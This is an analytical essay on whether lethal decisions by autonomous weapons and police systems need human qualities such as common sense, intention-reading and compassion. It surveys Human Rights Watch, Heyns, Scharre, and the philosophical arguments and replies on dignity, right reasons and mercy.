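# Meaningful Human Judgement in Lethal Decisions by Autonomous Weapons and Police Systems

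## The claim that killing requires human qualities

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Since about 2010, scientists, campaigners and United Nations experts have urged states to ban or restrict such weapons. One of their main arguments is that deciding to kill takes common sense, a grasp of what other people intend, and compassion, and that machines lack all three. Defenders of the weapons answer that frightened or angry people with guns often lack these qualities too, and that the law requires less than the critics suppose. The dispute began over war and now extends to policing, where the rules on force are stricter.

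### A decision on a mountainside

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on the Pentagon's guidelines for autonomous weapons, described one lethal decision in a public talk, Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018). His sniper team had climbed a mountain in Afghanistan by night to watch for Taliban fighters crossing from Pakistan. At sunrise the men found that they had little cover and that the nearby village knew where they were. A girl of perhaps five or six came out with a couple of goats and walked a long circle around the team, watching them. They heard a radio chirp, and later realised that she had been reporting their position. After she left, Taliban fighters soon arrived, and the gunfight brought out the whole village, so the team had to leave. Burt (2018), writing about Scharre's book of the same title, dates the episode to 2004 but says the soldiers simply moved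 away and regrouped in a safer place.

Afterwards the team discussed what to do if it happened again, such as detaining the civilian and searching for a radio, or working out how many hours they had before the person could get back to the village. Nobody suggested shooting. Scharre believes the laws of war would have allowed them to shoot the girl, because she was scouting for the enemy and whether someone is a target depends on conduct, not age. A lawyer could contest his reading, for instance by asking whether soldiers who can detain a child may shoot her instead.

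This story involves each of the disputed capacities. *Common sense* here means the ability to see what a situation is and which features of it matter, including in cases nobody foresaw. The soldiers had to notice that a child with goats, an ordinary sight on a hillside, was doing something else. *Intention-reading* means inferring what a person intends to do from behaviour, expression and context. The team inferred at once that the girl had come to look them over, and only later that she was talking to someone. Scharre also inferred that somebody had forced her into the work and that she wanted no part in the war, which bears more on what she deserved than on what she would do next. *Compassion* means concern for another's suffering that can move someone to hold back force, including lawful force. It presumably explains why shooting her never came up, though the story cannot prove this, since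 a simple taboo on killing small children would have had the same effect.

The capacities to read intentions and to care about people can exist separately. A good swindler reads intentions without caring about anyone, and a kind soldier can badly misread a scene. Campaigners sometimes argue that one depends on the other. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (Human Rights Watch, 2025), for example, argues that a machine could not predict people's emotions or actions because it has no emotions itself. That is a conjecture about how intention-reading works, and tests of machines can support or refute it.

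Scharre concludes from the episode that a machine programmed to comply with the laws of war would have killed the girl. This does not follow, because the law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and an engineer could add a rule that the weapon never fires on a child. But somebody would have had to think of the child beforehand, and common sense is useful in the cases that a rule's author did not foresee.

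### Which weapons are in question

*Losing Humanity* (2012), published by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sorts robotic weapons by how people are involved in their use. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon uses force only on a person's command. With a human *on the loop*, it can select targets and fire while a person watches and can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, it selects targets and fires with no human input. A remotely piloted drone has a human in the loop because a crew member, possibly on another continent, watches the video and fires.

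A supervisor may be unable to use the power to override a weapon, because machine processing can take nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind it. Both Human Rights Watch and the UN investigator Christof Heyns therefore counted a weapon as autonomous when the person on the loop could not really intervene. Heyns also warned against taking the word "autonomous" to imply free will. People still set the weapon's goals and activate it.

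Scharre draws the line another way, by how much the person must know at launch. A pilot who fires an anti-radiation missile has already detected a particular enemy radar, and the missile homes in on its signal. The Israeli Harpy can search over hundreds of kilometres for up to two and a half hours, so whoever launches it need only think it likely that there are enemy radars somewhere in the area. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon by the definition used here, and so is a ship's defensive gun in its automatic mode, which shoots at incoming missiles that match a set speed, altitude and radar signature. Shooting down a missile does not call for compassion, and a radar has no intentions to judge, although it may have a crew. The claim that killing requires human qualities applies fully only where the machine selects people, or objects with people in or near them.

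Decision-support systems, which propose targets or assessments to a person who formally decides, fall outside the definition. Human Rights Watch accepts in its 2025 report that such tools are not autonomous weapons, but points out that they rely on the same processes an autonomous weapon would use for the same task. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can also lead an operator to approve targets with hardly any thought, so that a person formally makes the decision without applying human qualities to it.

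### The legal terms

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Human rights law protects people against abuses by states in peace and war, and forbids arbitrary killing. During armed conflict, the more specific rules of IHL largely determine which killings count as arbitrary.

The IHL rule of *distinction* allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection while their hostile acts last, and Scharre bases his view of the girl on this rule. Fighters gain protection when they are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight because of surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. In war, *proportionality* bans attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. In policing, it means that officers may use only as much force as the threat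 justifies. Lethal force in policing must also be a last resort.

*Meaningful human control* is the requirement that people have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force for the decision to be theirs. States and scholars disagree about how much is enough.

### How the claim reached the United Nations

Calls to ban autonomous weapons predate *Losing Humanity*, the Human Rights Watch report that made them famous. According to Duck of Minerva (2012), a blog on international relations, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers, proposed a norm against autonomous weapons at a meeting in Berlin in 2010, and Article 36, a British organisation, became the first NGO to suggest an outright ban in April 2012. Human Rights Watch joined them that November and was the most influential NGO to do so until then. *Losing Humanity* made the weapons'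 lack of human qualities central to the case for a ban.

The argument is partly legal and partly goes beyond the law. The legal part is that to tell a fearful civilian from a threatening fighter, a soldier must understand the intentions behind someone's actions, "something a robot could not do". According to an early critical reply on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, the reasoning is that the states likely to field such weapons first had mostly been fighting insurgents, who wear no uniform and whom soldiers often have to identify by their conduct, so better sensors would not be enough.

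The other half of the argument is about compassion, which Human Rights Watch called an important check on the killing of civilians. A dictator who orders troops to fire on his own people has to worry that the troops will turn on him, and he would not have that worry with robots. One objection is that emotion also drives soldiers to kill civilians. The organisation answered that emotions do not always lead to irrational killing and that a person who empathises with another is more reluctant to harm him. Both points are surely true of some people some of the time, but examples cannot show how often compassion stops soldiers from firing or how often fear or hatred makes them fire.

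Five months later, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, Christof Heyns (2013), gave a longer list in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. He wrote that armed conflict and IHL often require "human judgement, common sense, appreciation of the larger picture", together with an understanding of people's intentions and values and a sense of where events are heading. He made a weaker claim about compassion and intuition, writing that decisions over life and death in armed conflict "may require" them. He was also cautious about humans, saying only that they "at least might possess these qualities".

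Heyns was fairly even-handed about people and machines. He noted that robots would not act out of revenge, panic or prejudice, and that they do not rape. A soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once to save his own life, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only when fired upon. If machines could be made to comply with the law better than people do, states might have a duty to use them. He thought compliance would depend on the setting. A system that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might satisfy the law, while one that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. He asked states for national moratoria and placed the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the weapons.

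On 30 May 2013, twenty-four states took part in the UN Human Rights Council's discussion of the report. Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* records that Brazil said robots should not make lethal decisions, Pakistan wanted a pre-emptive ban, and only the United Kingdom rejected a moratorium, because it considered existing law sufficient. The European Union also considered existing law sufficient but wanted further talks in an arms control forum. At side events, campaigners were already speaking of "meaningful human control", meaning control over each strike. By November, 117 states had agreed to hold a meeting of experts on the subject, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* (2014).

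The Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, treats compassion as relevant to the right to life. In its General Comment 36, which Human Rights Watch quotes, the Committee wrote that developing autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raises "difficult legal and ethical questions". It concluded that states should not develop such weapons or put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life.

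This is weaker than it may sound, because raising a difficult question about a weapon does not make it unlawful, and the "unless" allows for a weapon that passes the test. The phrase is also ambiguous, since it may describe every autonomous weapon or only those that lack the two qualities. In the 2025 report, Human Rights Watch calls compassion and judgement "necessary to uphold the right to life", but a little later it concedes that the right does not require compassion in particular, though compassion can help an officer keep force proportionate. The two statements are consistent only if "necessary" means something different in each.

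### Three senses of "needed"

A capacity may be needed for a lethal decision in at least three senses:

1. Decisions turn out better with it.
2. The law demands it.
3. It is part of what makes a killing permissible, whatever the outcome.

The claim that killing requires human qualities has an instrumental, a legal and a constitutive sense. Each sense requires different evidence, and much of the argument over autonomous weapons goes wrong when people answer a claim made in one sense with evidence that bears on another.

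The instrumental claim is a factual one about whether fewer civilians die, and more surrendering soldiers live, when someone with these capacities decides. Records of what soldiers and police officers do can help settle it, as can tests of machines and experiments on people who decide with a machine's advice. The comparison has to be between a real machine and the real person who would otherwise do the job. Heyns reports defenders of the weapons as saying that human conduct is "not always a very high standard". Any answer will also be limited to a particular setting and time, since a system that can pick out a submarine in open water may be useless in a crowded street, and later versions may succeed where it failed. Other ways of getting the same result count too, so if a rule against firing on children spares as many of them as compassion does, compassion is not needed for that purpose in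 the instrumental sense.

The evidence that bears on the legal claim is treaty text, authoritative interpretation, state practice and court decisions. Much depends on whether the law requires a particular result or a human decision-maker. If it requires only a result, such as attacks that strike fighters and spare civilians, then a human capacity matters legally only to the extent that nothing else can secure that result, which is a technical question. Scharre leans towards this view, saying that the laws of war concern effects on the battlefield and do not specify that a human must make targeting decisions. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whose view Heyns sets out, holds that IHL implicitly requires a human decision to use lethal force, that nobody may delegate this decision to an automated process, and that deaths resulting from such a process are arbitrary however accurate it is. Prevailing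 interpretations of the proportionality rule give Asaro some support. They appeal to "common sense", "good faith" and the "reasonable military commander", and whoever framed those standards had a person in mind, though it is harder to say whether they also excluded everything else.

Heyns put the constitutive claim most sharply. He asked whether it is inherently wrong to let machines determine whom to kill, even if they comply with IHL and save lives on average. If it is, no degree of technical competence could justify their use, even against enemy fighters. He thought it might be wrong because a human being ought to make the decision and bear the moral burden of each life lost. Testing the machines cannot refute this claim, which already assumes good results, so it has to be judged by philosophical argument. Facts can still weaken it somewhat, since an argument that relies on a soldier's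 moment of deliberation is less persuasive wherever soldiers have no such moment.

The story of the girl on the mountain is usually used to support the critics of autonomous weapons, and most readers will agree with Scharre that shooting her would have been wrong even if it was lawful. But the wrong would have been her death, whether a person or a machine had fired. The case is good evidence that lethal decisions should meet a higher standard than compliance with the law. It does not show whether a machine that met that standard and spared her would still have wronged her by making the decision.

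Opinion surveys can show how many people find killing by machines abhorrent, but not whether those people are right. Surveys therefore can't prove that killing requires human qualities, but they may still support the legal case against autonomous weapons. The Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of IHL, refers to "the dictates of public conscience", and both Human Rights Watch and Heyns read it as prohibiting weapons that violate those dictates.

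## Philosophical arguments from moral judgement and dignity

If a human decision is part of what makes a killing permissible, then sending a machine to kill is wrong even when it picks the right targets. Critics have felt that this is so but have struggled to explain why. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offer two objections in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They wanted objections that no advance in engineering could remove and that would not also condemn driverless cars.

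### Judgement without a rulebook

John Danaher sets out their argument from uncodifiable judgement in *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

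The argument applies to autonomous weapons only if whoever kills in war must be a moral agent, able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. This requirement comes from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight.

Purves and his co-authors mainly argue that nobody can codify moral judgement. They cite John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle the code, there would be cases in which applying it mechanically would strike us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that general principles play any part in moral judgement. Drafting rules for a weapon shows how hard codification is. A ban on firing at children would need an exception for a fifteen-year-old who is firing a machine gun at a hospital, and that exception would need further exceptions.

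In *Robots and Respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a related complaint about the "ethical governor", the roboticist Ronald Arkin's proposal to build compliance with ethical rules into the weapon. Sparrow argues that a set of rules might distinguish murder from other killing but would not capture why murder is a great evil, which people understand through a network of moral and emotional responses.

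The claim about how machines work is weaker. Purves and his co-authors barely defend it, relying on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer follows a discrete list of instructions and so can never reproduce the tacit knowledge that people use. That fairly describes programs in which programmers write down what to do in each kind of case. But in machine learning, engineers give a program many labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down the principle behind the answers, and often nobody could state it afterwards. Programs have learned to tell dogs from wolves in photographs, for example, although no one has a usable list of rules for doing so. Danaher raised machine learning as an objection in 2015, along with the more distant possibility of emulating a human brain on a computer.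 Since then, language models have learned to discuss moral cases that no programmer listed, though how well they judge those cases needs to be tested.

A defender of the argument can answer that a trained program is still a very long list of instructions, but this changes the meaning of "codifiable". McDowell was talking about rules that a person could formulate and apply, and he gave no reason to think that good judgement is beyond all computation. The argument therefore fails as it stands. If a program's unreadable numbers count as a code, the claim that judgement is uncodifiable needs a new defence, and if they do not, machines can do without a code. People, too, presumably acquire judgement from upbringing and from cases rather than from a list.

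Purves and his co-authors admit that their premises might be false, but say that if true, they hold for every future machine, so the objection does not depend on current technology. This is correct but offers little reassurance, because the premises rest on contested views about minds and morality. Danaher is not certain of them, and he doubts that anyone could prove them firmly enough to settle what armies may use.

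A weaker version of the worry remains. A program that learns from examples depends on the judgement of the people who labelled them, and people disagree about hard moral cases. Rare cases, such as the girl with the goats, may hardly appear among the examples. The machine could refer hard cases to a person, but Sparrow objects that it would need ethical judgement to recognise them. This objection seems too strong, since a junior doctor can often tell that a patient is beyond her skill without knowing the diagnosis. Still, a machine that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer will not refer the case. All these worries concern how well the machine performs, so improving it could answer them.

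Purves and his co-authors also leave open what moral judgement consists of, if not rules. They mention practical wisdom, conscious experience, and a capacity for adjusting principles and particular verdicts until they fit together. If moral judgement requires consciousness, then it does not matter whether it can be codified, and the objection is that a machine has no conscious mind to do the judging, however good its verdicts are. Their other argument takes up that objection.

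### A killer with no reasons

Danaher asks readers to imagine a soldier who has sound moral judgement but is slow and fallible in the field, and who attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time. A machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. The numbers are invented, but they make it hard to insist on the soldier. Purves and his co-authors accept that machines may make fewer factual mistakes and fewer practical ones, such as firing too late. They reply that choosing correctly is not enough. Two of them restated the argument from right reasons in a later paper with Michael Skerker (Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*). In outline it goes like this:

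1. Those who kill in war ought to act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes mental states such as beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness.
3. Machines have no such states, at least for the foreseeable future.
4. Therefore a machine cannot kill for the right reasons, even if it always kills the right people.

The requirement to act for the right reasons has a long history. Augustine and Aquinas both cared about the state of a soldier's will as well as his actions. A case in which everything else is equal tests this requirement. An enemy mortar crew is shelling a town. In one version, a conscientious soldier weighs the lives in the town against those of the crew and fires. In the other, a machine matches the mortar to its database and fires. In both, the same four men die at the same moment from the same kind of shell, and nobody else is hurt.

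It is hard to name anything the four men lost in the second version but kept in the first. They never knew what the soldier was thinking. If the machine's attack was worse, the difference lay in the attacker, just as a gift given out of vanity is worse than one given out of kindness because of the giver's motive. Purves and colleagues would accept something like this, since they appeal to what we think of soldiers' motives. They ask us to imagine a racist who kills only lawful targets but out of hatred, and a sociopath who obeys the rules but is unmoved by moral reasons. They think a policy of sending large numbers of sociopaths to fight would be wrong.

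The racist is a poor comparison for the machine, because he has a bad reason and the machine has none. The sociopath is a closer comparison, but part of our unease about him is surely practical, since we suspect that a man who does not care whom he kills will break the rules when nobody is looking. Once we stipulate that he never will, much of that unease disappears. A little may remain, and the example supports the argument only to that extent.

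Skerker and colleagues concede that the objection that machines cannot act for the right reasons "cuts both ways". Machines cannot act for the wrong reasons either, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them. Establishing whether most do would require evidence from the records of war.

In the second version of the mortar case, however, the commander who sent the machine to stop the shelling did have reasons, so one could say that she killed the crew for the right reason, using a machine. Purves and his co-authors answer that such a weapon is not inert, because its whole purpose is to decide who should live or die. But we do not fault an artillery shell for lacking the right reasons, so their argument requires the machine to be enough of an agent for its lack of reasons to matter. Yet it also requires the machine to be so mindless that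 it cannot have any.

Purves and colleagues' view has the odd implication that a weapon could escape a moral objection by becoming less discriminating. They accept that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine, because only the discriminating mine chooses its victims. They add that the discriminating mine might still be the better weapon overall.

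They do not claim that their objection is decisive, and write that it might well be overridden if autonomous weapons could be expected to cut civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000. The argument therefore supports preferring human soldiers when other things are roughly equal, but it does not support a ban. One can also resist the argument without reducing ethics to counting deaths. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend the use of killer robots within just war theory, while assuming that the total benefit to some people cannot justify wronging others.

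### What the person killed is owed

Arguments from dignity focus on the person killed. Their proponents agree that a machine's accuracy does not determine whether it should be allowed to kill, but they disagree about what the person killed was owed.

Christof Heyns, the former UN investigator, wrote in 2016 that the choice to use force is so grave that a human being must "decide afresh" each time, even if a machine would be more accurate. A year later, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, he answered a question that his UN report had left open by arguing that machines should not hold power over life and death, even if they outperform people and could save many lives. He writes that the pilot of an armed drone is physically absent from the killing, while someone who activates an autonomous weapon is "psychologically" absent too, because she does not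 decide on the spot to open fire. He calls the result "death by algorithm", but he accepts autonomous weapons that remain under meaningful human control.

Peter Asaro made a more legal version of the argument in 2012. His rule against delegating the decision to kill requires a human to determine, in each case, that the killing is legitimate. On this view, a target, much like a defendant, is owed a person's judgement of their case.

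Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer (2019) argue that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to a data point and cannot understand what it means to take a life. They also think something is lost when no soldier has the killing on their conscience. In their view, the target is owed recognition as a human being by a killer capable of giving it.

Sparrow's account is the most careful and the most tentative. He builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war, anything we intentionally do to a person must be aimed at him as a subject. On this view, fighting justly involves a relationship between people, in which the attacker acknowledges what about the other person makes him liable to attack. When a machine picks the target, no person seems to fill the attacker's role in that relationship.

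But Sparrow recognises that this assumes the robot does the killing. One could equally treat the robot as a tool, in which case the relationship holds between its victims and the officer who launched it. She does not know whom she will kill, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime, even though it causes him no suffering, because it expresses contempt for his humanity. The duty to show respect applies in every society, though what counts as mutilation varies. If people generally regard being killed by a robot as degrading, sending a robot to kill someone degrades him. Sparrow concludes that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves, though he admits that the case is much weaker than critics might like.

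Other critics appeal to the victim's experience. Ozlem Ulgen, drawing on data about drone killings in Yemen, argues that people suffer more psychological harm when a machine targets them than when a soldier does. But drones have human pilots, so this evidence cannot show that autonomy makes the harm worse. Victims of a bombing also cannot tell whether a person or a machine released the bomb.

### Does the machine decide?

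The most direct reply to these arguments comes from the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics who warn against letting machines decide whom to kill are treating the machines as people, because autonomous weapons do not "decide" at all. They carry out targeting rules that people gave them. He gives the example of a rule that tells the weapon to aim and fire if the camera image matches one in a database with a probability above 95 per cent, and otherwise to keep searching. When such a weapon kills, he argues, whoever chose which kinds of people and objects it would attack has decided to kill. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), on the Blog of the APA, makes the same point when it describes the robots of the near future as inheriting their goals from humans.

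This answers the objection that nobody decided. It also helps answer the concern that nobody bears the burden of conscience, since the person who activates the weapon can be troubled by what it did. Rosert and Sauer could reply that she will be less troubled if she never sees whom it killed. Heller admits that her reaction may be weaker than a soldier's or a drone pilot's, but he considers this a difference of degree.

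Heller's reply that the machine is a tool is less effective against Heyns, because it does not settle whether a person is owed a decision about himself or whether a decision about a class that turns out to include him is enough. Suppose a commander sends out a weapon on Monday to attack enemy fighters in a valley, and on Thursday it kills a conscript who arrived on Wednesday. The commander decided to kill fighters in the valley, but nobody decided to kill that conscript in particular. Heller accepts that nobody can know beforehand each target such a weapon will engage.

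Machine learning makes Heller's position harder to defend. His sample rule is one that a person could write and read, but if a weapon has learned from examples what a fighter looks like, nobody chose the rule it follows. Somebody chose the examples and the commander chose to use the weapon, but this is a less direct human choice than Heller's language suggests. Sparrow notes that the more advocates praise a weapon's capacity for complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that the weapon merely transmits its user's intentions. Defenders of autonomous weapons who cite machine learning to answer the argument that judgement cannot be codified can therefore rely less on Heller's position.

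Another defence is that the machine does act with some independence, but that this does not matter. MacIntosh (2017) compares deploying a robot to sending a soldier into battle or a police officer on patrol. In each case we deputise an agent that we do not then directly control, and law and morality have long regulated such arrangements. But we deputise people partly because they can understand the duties we give them, and critics dispute whether a machine can be a deputy at all.

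Skerker, Purves and Jenkins argue that soldiers give up the right not to be attacked as part of a reciprocal arrangement with enemy soldiers. A soldier can give up this right only to someone capable of bearing duties in return, which requires an appreciation of the value of human life. Machines lack that appreciation, so in their view a commander cannot transfer her permission to kill to a machine. Similarly, an accountant whose client lets him see her financial papers may not send them to another firm, and an executive may not hand over a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. An ordinary gun does not raise this problem because the soldier does the targeting.

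This is the clearest attempt to say what is special about autonomy, but it depends on what counts as "targeting". If Heller is right that the commander targets the enemy by means of the machine, she has transferred nothing, though she may have if the machine does some of the targeting itself. The contract is also a philosopher's model, not an agreement soldiers have made, and the three philosophers say they aim to explain a widespread aversion, not to convert sceptics. One could just as well imagine soldiers agreeing to let machines target them in return for fewer mistakes.

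### Artillery, mines and bombers

The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the intent of the person who starts an attack should be directly linked to the outcome. With an autonomous weapon that link is looser, because the user does not know exactly what it will strike, where or when. This version of the objection does not depend on what a machine is.

Heller answers that armies have long fought this way. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range. The CAPTOR, a deep-water mine of the Cold War, detected Soviet submarines by their sound and fired a torpedo at any that came close. Soldiers firing a barrage cover an area without aiming at anyone in particular. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the faces of the people below, and most American drone killings, according to Heller, have been "signature strikes" on groups of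 unidentified men whose behaviour fitted a pattern. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher also observes that every feature of autonomous weapons that seems to offend against dignity may be present in conventional acts of war. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist, similarly concluded in 2019 that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several senses of that ambiguous word, but that other weapons and technologies do too, and that opponents would be unwise to rest their case on dignity alone.

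Among Heller's examples, the torpedo and the mine select their own targets, so they are already autonomous weapons by the usual definition. They show that states have tolerated autonomous attacks on crewed submarines. Bombing and barrage fire are not autonomous, but they show that anonymous killing is older than autonomous weapons. Neither kind of example shows that the practice is acceptable. Heller writes that states have used such weapons for decades "without significant ethical objection", but signature strikes have had many critics, and most states have renounced anti-personnel landmines by treaty. Someone who believes in the dignity argument can consistently conclude that much of modern warfare is wrong.

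Rosert and Sauer argue that reducing someone to a data point violates their dignity. If so, a signature strike violates it too, even though a person gives the order. The drone crew understands what it means to kill, but so does the commander who launches an autonomous weapon, and in both cases the victim is targeted for matching a pattern. Rosert and Sauer's argument therefore works only as a criticism of impersonal killing in general. Asaro's argument must require a human determination about either each *person* or each *attack*. The first requirement would rule out most artillery fire, and the second would permit any autonomous weapon whose user had judged the attack carefully enough beforehand.

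Heyns's demand for a fresh decision does separate the cases to some extent. A bomber crew decides at the time of the attack to bomb a particular place, whereas a weapon that searches a valley for three days acts on a decision that may be days old. This is an objection to autonomy itself, and it gets stronger the longer the weapon operates and the larger the area it covers. But Heyns accepts that a commander who sends a weapon into an area free of civilians has made the necessary distinctions in advance, so he must treat freshness as a matter of degree. It is harder to explain why a fresh decision is owed to the victim. The crew knows no more about the people it bombs than the killer of the conscript in the valley knew about him. A recent decision is more likely to be right because circumstances change, but that argument concerns mistakes rather than dignity.

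Sparrow's argument from convention is the version that best withstands Heller's reply. On this view, the commander does the killing, and the wrong lies in her choice of means. The argument can apply to autonomous weapons without applying to bombers, because people may regard only the former as degrading. But it holds only as long as the convention does, and a generation used to autonomous weapons might not see them as insulting. Skerker and colleagues are also not persuaded that public hostility makes a weapon evil in itself. Poison gas and napalm have a bad reputation because of the suffering they cause, and an autonomous weapon need not cause more suffering than a rifle.

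On their own, the arguments from dignity give a reason to be wary of autonomous killing in war, and most of them give nearly as much reason to be wary of killing from a distance. Having a human decide also matters for another reason, since a person can spare a target she could lawfully kill.

These arguments are much stronger in policing. Police have no tradition of barrage fire or high-altitude bombing that a defender of autonomous weapons could cite. As Heyns notes, the law of war lets commanders target categories of people, while human rights law requires whoever uses deadly force to identify a specific individual who poses an immediate lethal threat. The law therefore already expects police officers to make a decision about a particular person in the moment, a kind of decision that is hard to find in modern warfare.

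## Compassion and the freedom not to kill

In the spring of 1944, British soldiers at Anzio in Italy spotted a German soldier who was enjoying the fine weather and had not noticed he was exposed to their fire. They debated whether to kill him and decided to scare him away instead. Their sergeant said they should have shot the man, because he would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were. The philosopher Michael Walzer recounts the episode in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), and both critics and defenders of autonomous weapons now cite it.

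Walzer tells a similar story about George Orwell in the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw a half-dressed man running along the top of a trench, holding up his trousers with both hands. He had come to shoot "Fascists", but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature", and Orwell did not fire. (He admitted he was a poor shot and would probably have missed.) The rules of war allowed soldiers to kill the man in either story. Walzer still thinks such refusals are central to what those rules are for, because to say that someone has a right to life is to recognise a fellow creature whose person is as valuable as one's own.

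People often confuse two claims about compassion in the debate over autonomous weapons. The first is that compassion protects civilians, as Human Rights Watch argues. The law already forbids soldiers to attack civilians, so a machine that obeyed the law more reliably than soldiers do might protect civilians better without feeling anything. The second is that compassion may lead soldiers to spare fighters they could lawfully kill. Obedience to the law cannot replace compassion in these cases, because a perfectly law-abiding machine could have shot the German at Anzio.

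The proportionality rule does not forbid every attack that will kill civilians. A commander who calls off a lawful strike because a family lives next door does more than the law requires, and a machine that merely complied with the law would not save that family.

### A permission that nobody has to use

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus argued that humans should keep this choice in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016) and again in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022). Like Heller, he accepts that the weapon only carries out a human decision to attack, say, enemy combatants. But the weapon still makes what he calls a micro-choice, to attack this combatant rather than that one, and nobody can then revise the decision to kill. A soldier with orders to shoot can look at the man in front of him and lower his rifle. Leveringhaus thinks people must keep this freedom "not to pull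 the trigger" if they are to remain humane in war.

Leveringhaus accepts that an enemy soldier has no right to be spared, but argues that rights are only part of morality and that it can be permissible to kill someone and still better not to. Combatants often die because they were in the wrong place at the wrong time, without having done anything. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar point in 2021, objecting that autonomous weapons remove "the possibility for restraint", meaning a person's ability to hold back even when force would be lawful. Heyns wrote of moments when a soldier sees that killing is "lawful, but it's awful".

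In *Programmed to Obey*, the international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) turn this thought into an argument about the law of war. Shany sat on the UN Human Rights Committee when it issued General Comment 36. They grant for the sake of argument that machines might follow IHL better than soldiers, but object that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets without ever requiring them. Armies, and to some extent individual soldiers, choose how much of this permission to use. A machine that attacked every lawful target it found could bring war closer to total war without breaking any rule.

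Speed limits offer an everyday comparison. A police officer may be entitled to fine anyone who drives one mile an hour too fast, but few officers do. If the police install cameras that trigger a fine at that speed, driving on the road becomes quite different, although the law has not changed.

The argument assumes, however, that people will set the machine to use the full permission. A commander could restrict it to tanks or to a single hill, or decide not to launch it. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves say that the choice belongs to the soldier "and others in the chain of command", and only the soldier who sees the target would lose it. That loss still matters, because a general drafting rules at headquarters never sees the man holding up his trousers. Large numbers of cheap machines could also remove the limits that fatigue, reluctance and a shortage of soldiers place on how many lawful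 targets an army attacks.

Shany and Shereshevsky also value the choice for its own sake. Because a soldier might hold his fire out of compassion, on principle, or on a whim, the person in his sights can hope to be spared. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an autonomous person is part author of his own life, and they think a battlefield run by machines would make everyone on it feel that the outcome was fixed in advance.

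They prefer to speak of choice because arguments from compassion invite the reply that soldiers also feel anger and cruelty. But choice has the same problem. A soldier who is free to spare a man on a whim is also free to murder a prisoner on one, and the prisoner would be better off with a captor whose behaviour was fixed in advance.

### How much mercy there is to lose

Heller has several replies to the argument from compassion, the first of which is legal. Peter Asaro wrote that IHL explicitly requires combatants to apply compassion, and Heller says this is simply wrong. Soldiers may kill an enemy combatant anywhere and at any time unless he is hors de combat. In 2009 the International Committee of the Red Cross published guidance that derived from general principles a duty to use the least harmful means even against lawful targets. Key states and commentators largely rejected it, as Shany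 and Shereshevsky acknowledge.

Heller seems to be right that the law does not demand mercy, but Leveringhaus never said that it does. In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) finds that only one dignity-based argument against autonomous weapons, the argument from the absence of mercy, is both valid and distinct from other objections, such as the worry that machines will break the law. He still thinks it too weak to justify a global ban.

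Heller next replies, as he did about dignity, that most killing in modern war happens at a distance. Compassion plays little part when a crew bombs a target or a soldier fires a rocket at one 50 miles away, and even a drone operator sees people as little more than smudges on a screen. Leveringhaus answers that someone in the bomber must still decide whether to press the button, whereas nobody decides anything after the launch of an autonomous weapon. But an opportunity for mercy means little if nobody ever takes it. Dieter Birnbacher made this point by asking whether a terror bombing is any less cruel because the commander of the aircraft might in principle relent.

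How much mercy is lost therefore depends on whom the machine replaces. An army loses hardly any by replacing a rocket battery with an autonomous weapon, but it may lose a good deal by replacing riflemen or Scharre's sniper team.

Compassion also cannot stop a soldier from killing a civilian he mistakes for a fighter. Heller considers such mistakes by far the most common cause of civilian deaths in combat, and he cites an estimate that they caused 70 per cent of those deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. This seriously weakens Human Rights Watch's claim that compassion is a key safeguard for civilians, but does not refute it altogether. A soldier who dreads killing a child may look twice before he fires, and compassion can still lead a commander to call off a strike when he knows a family is next door.

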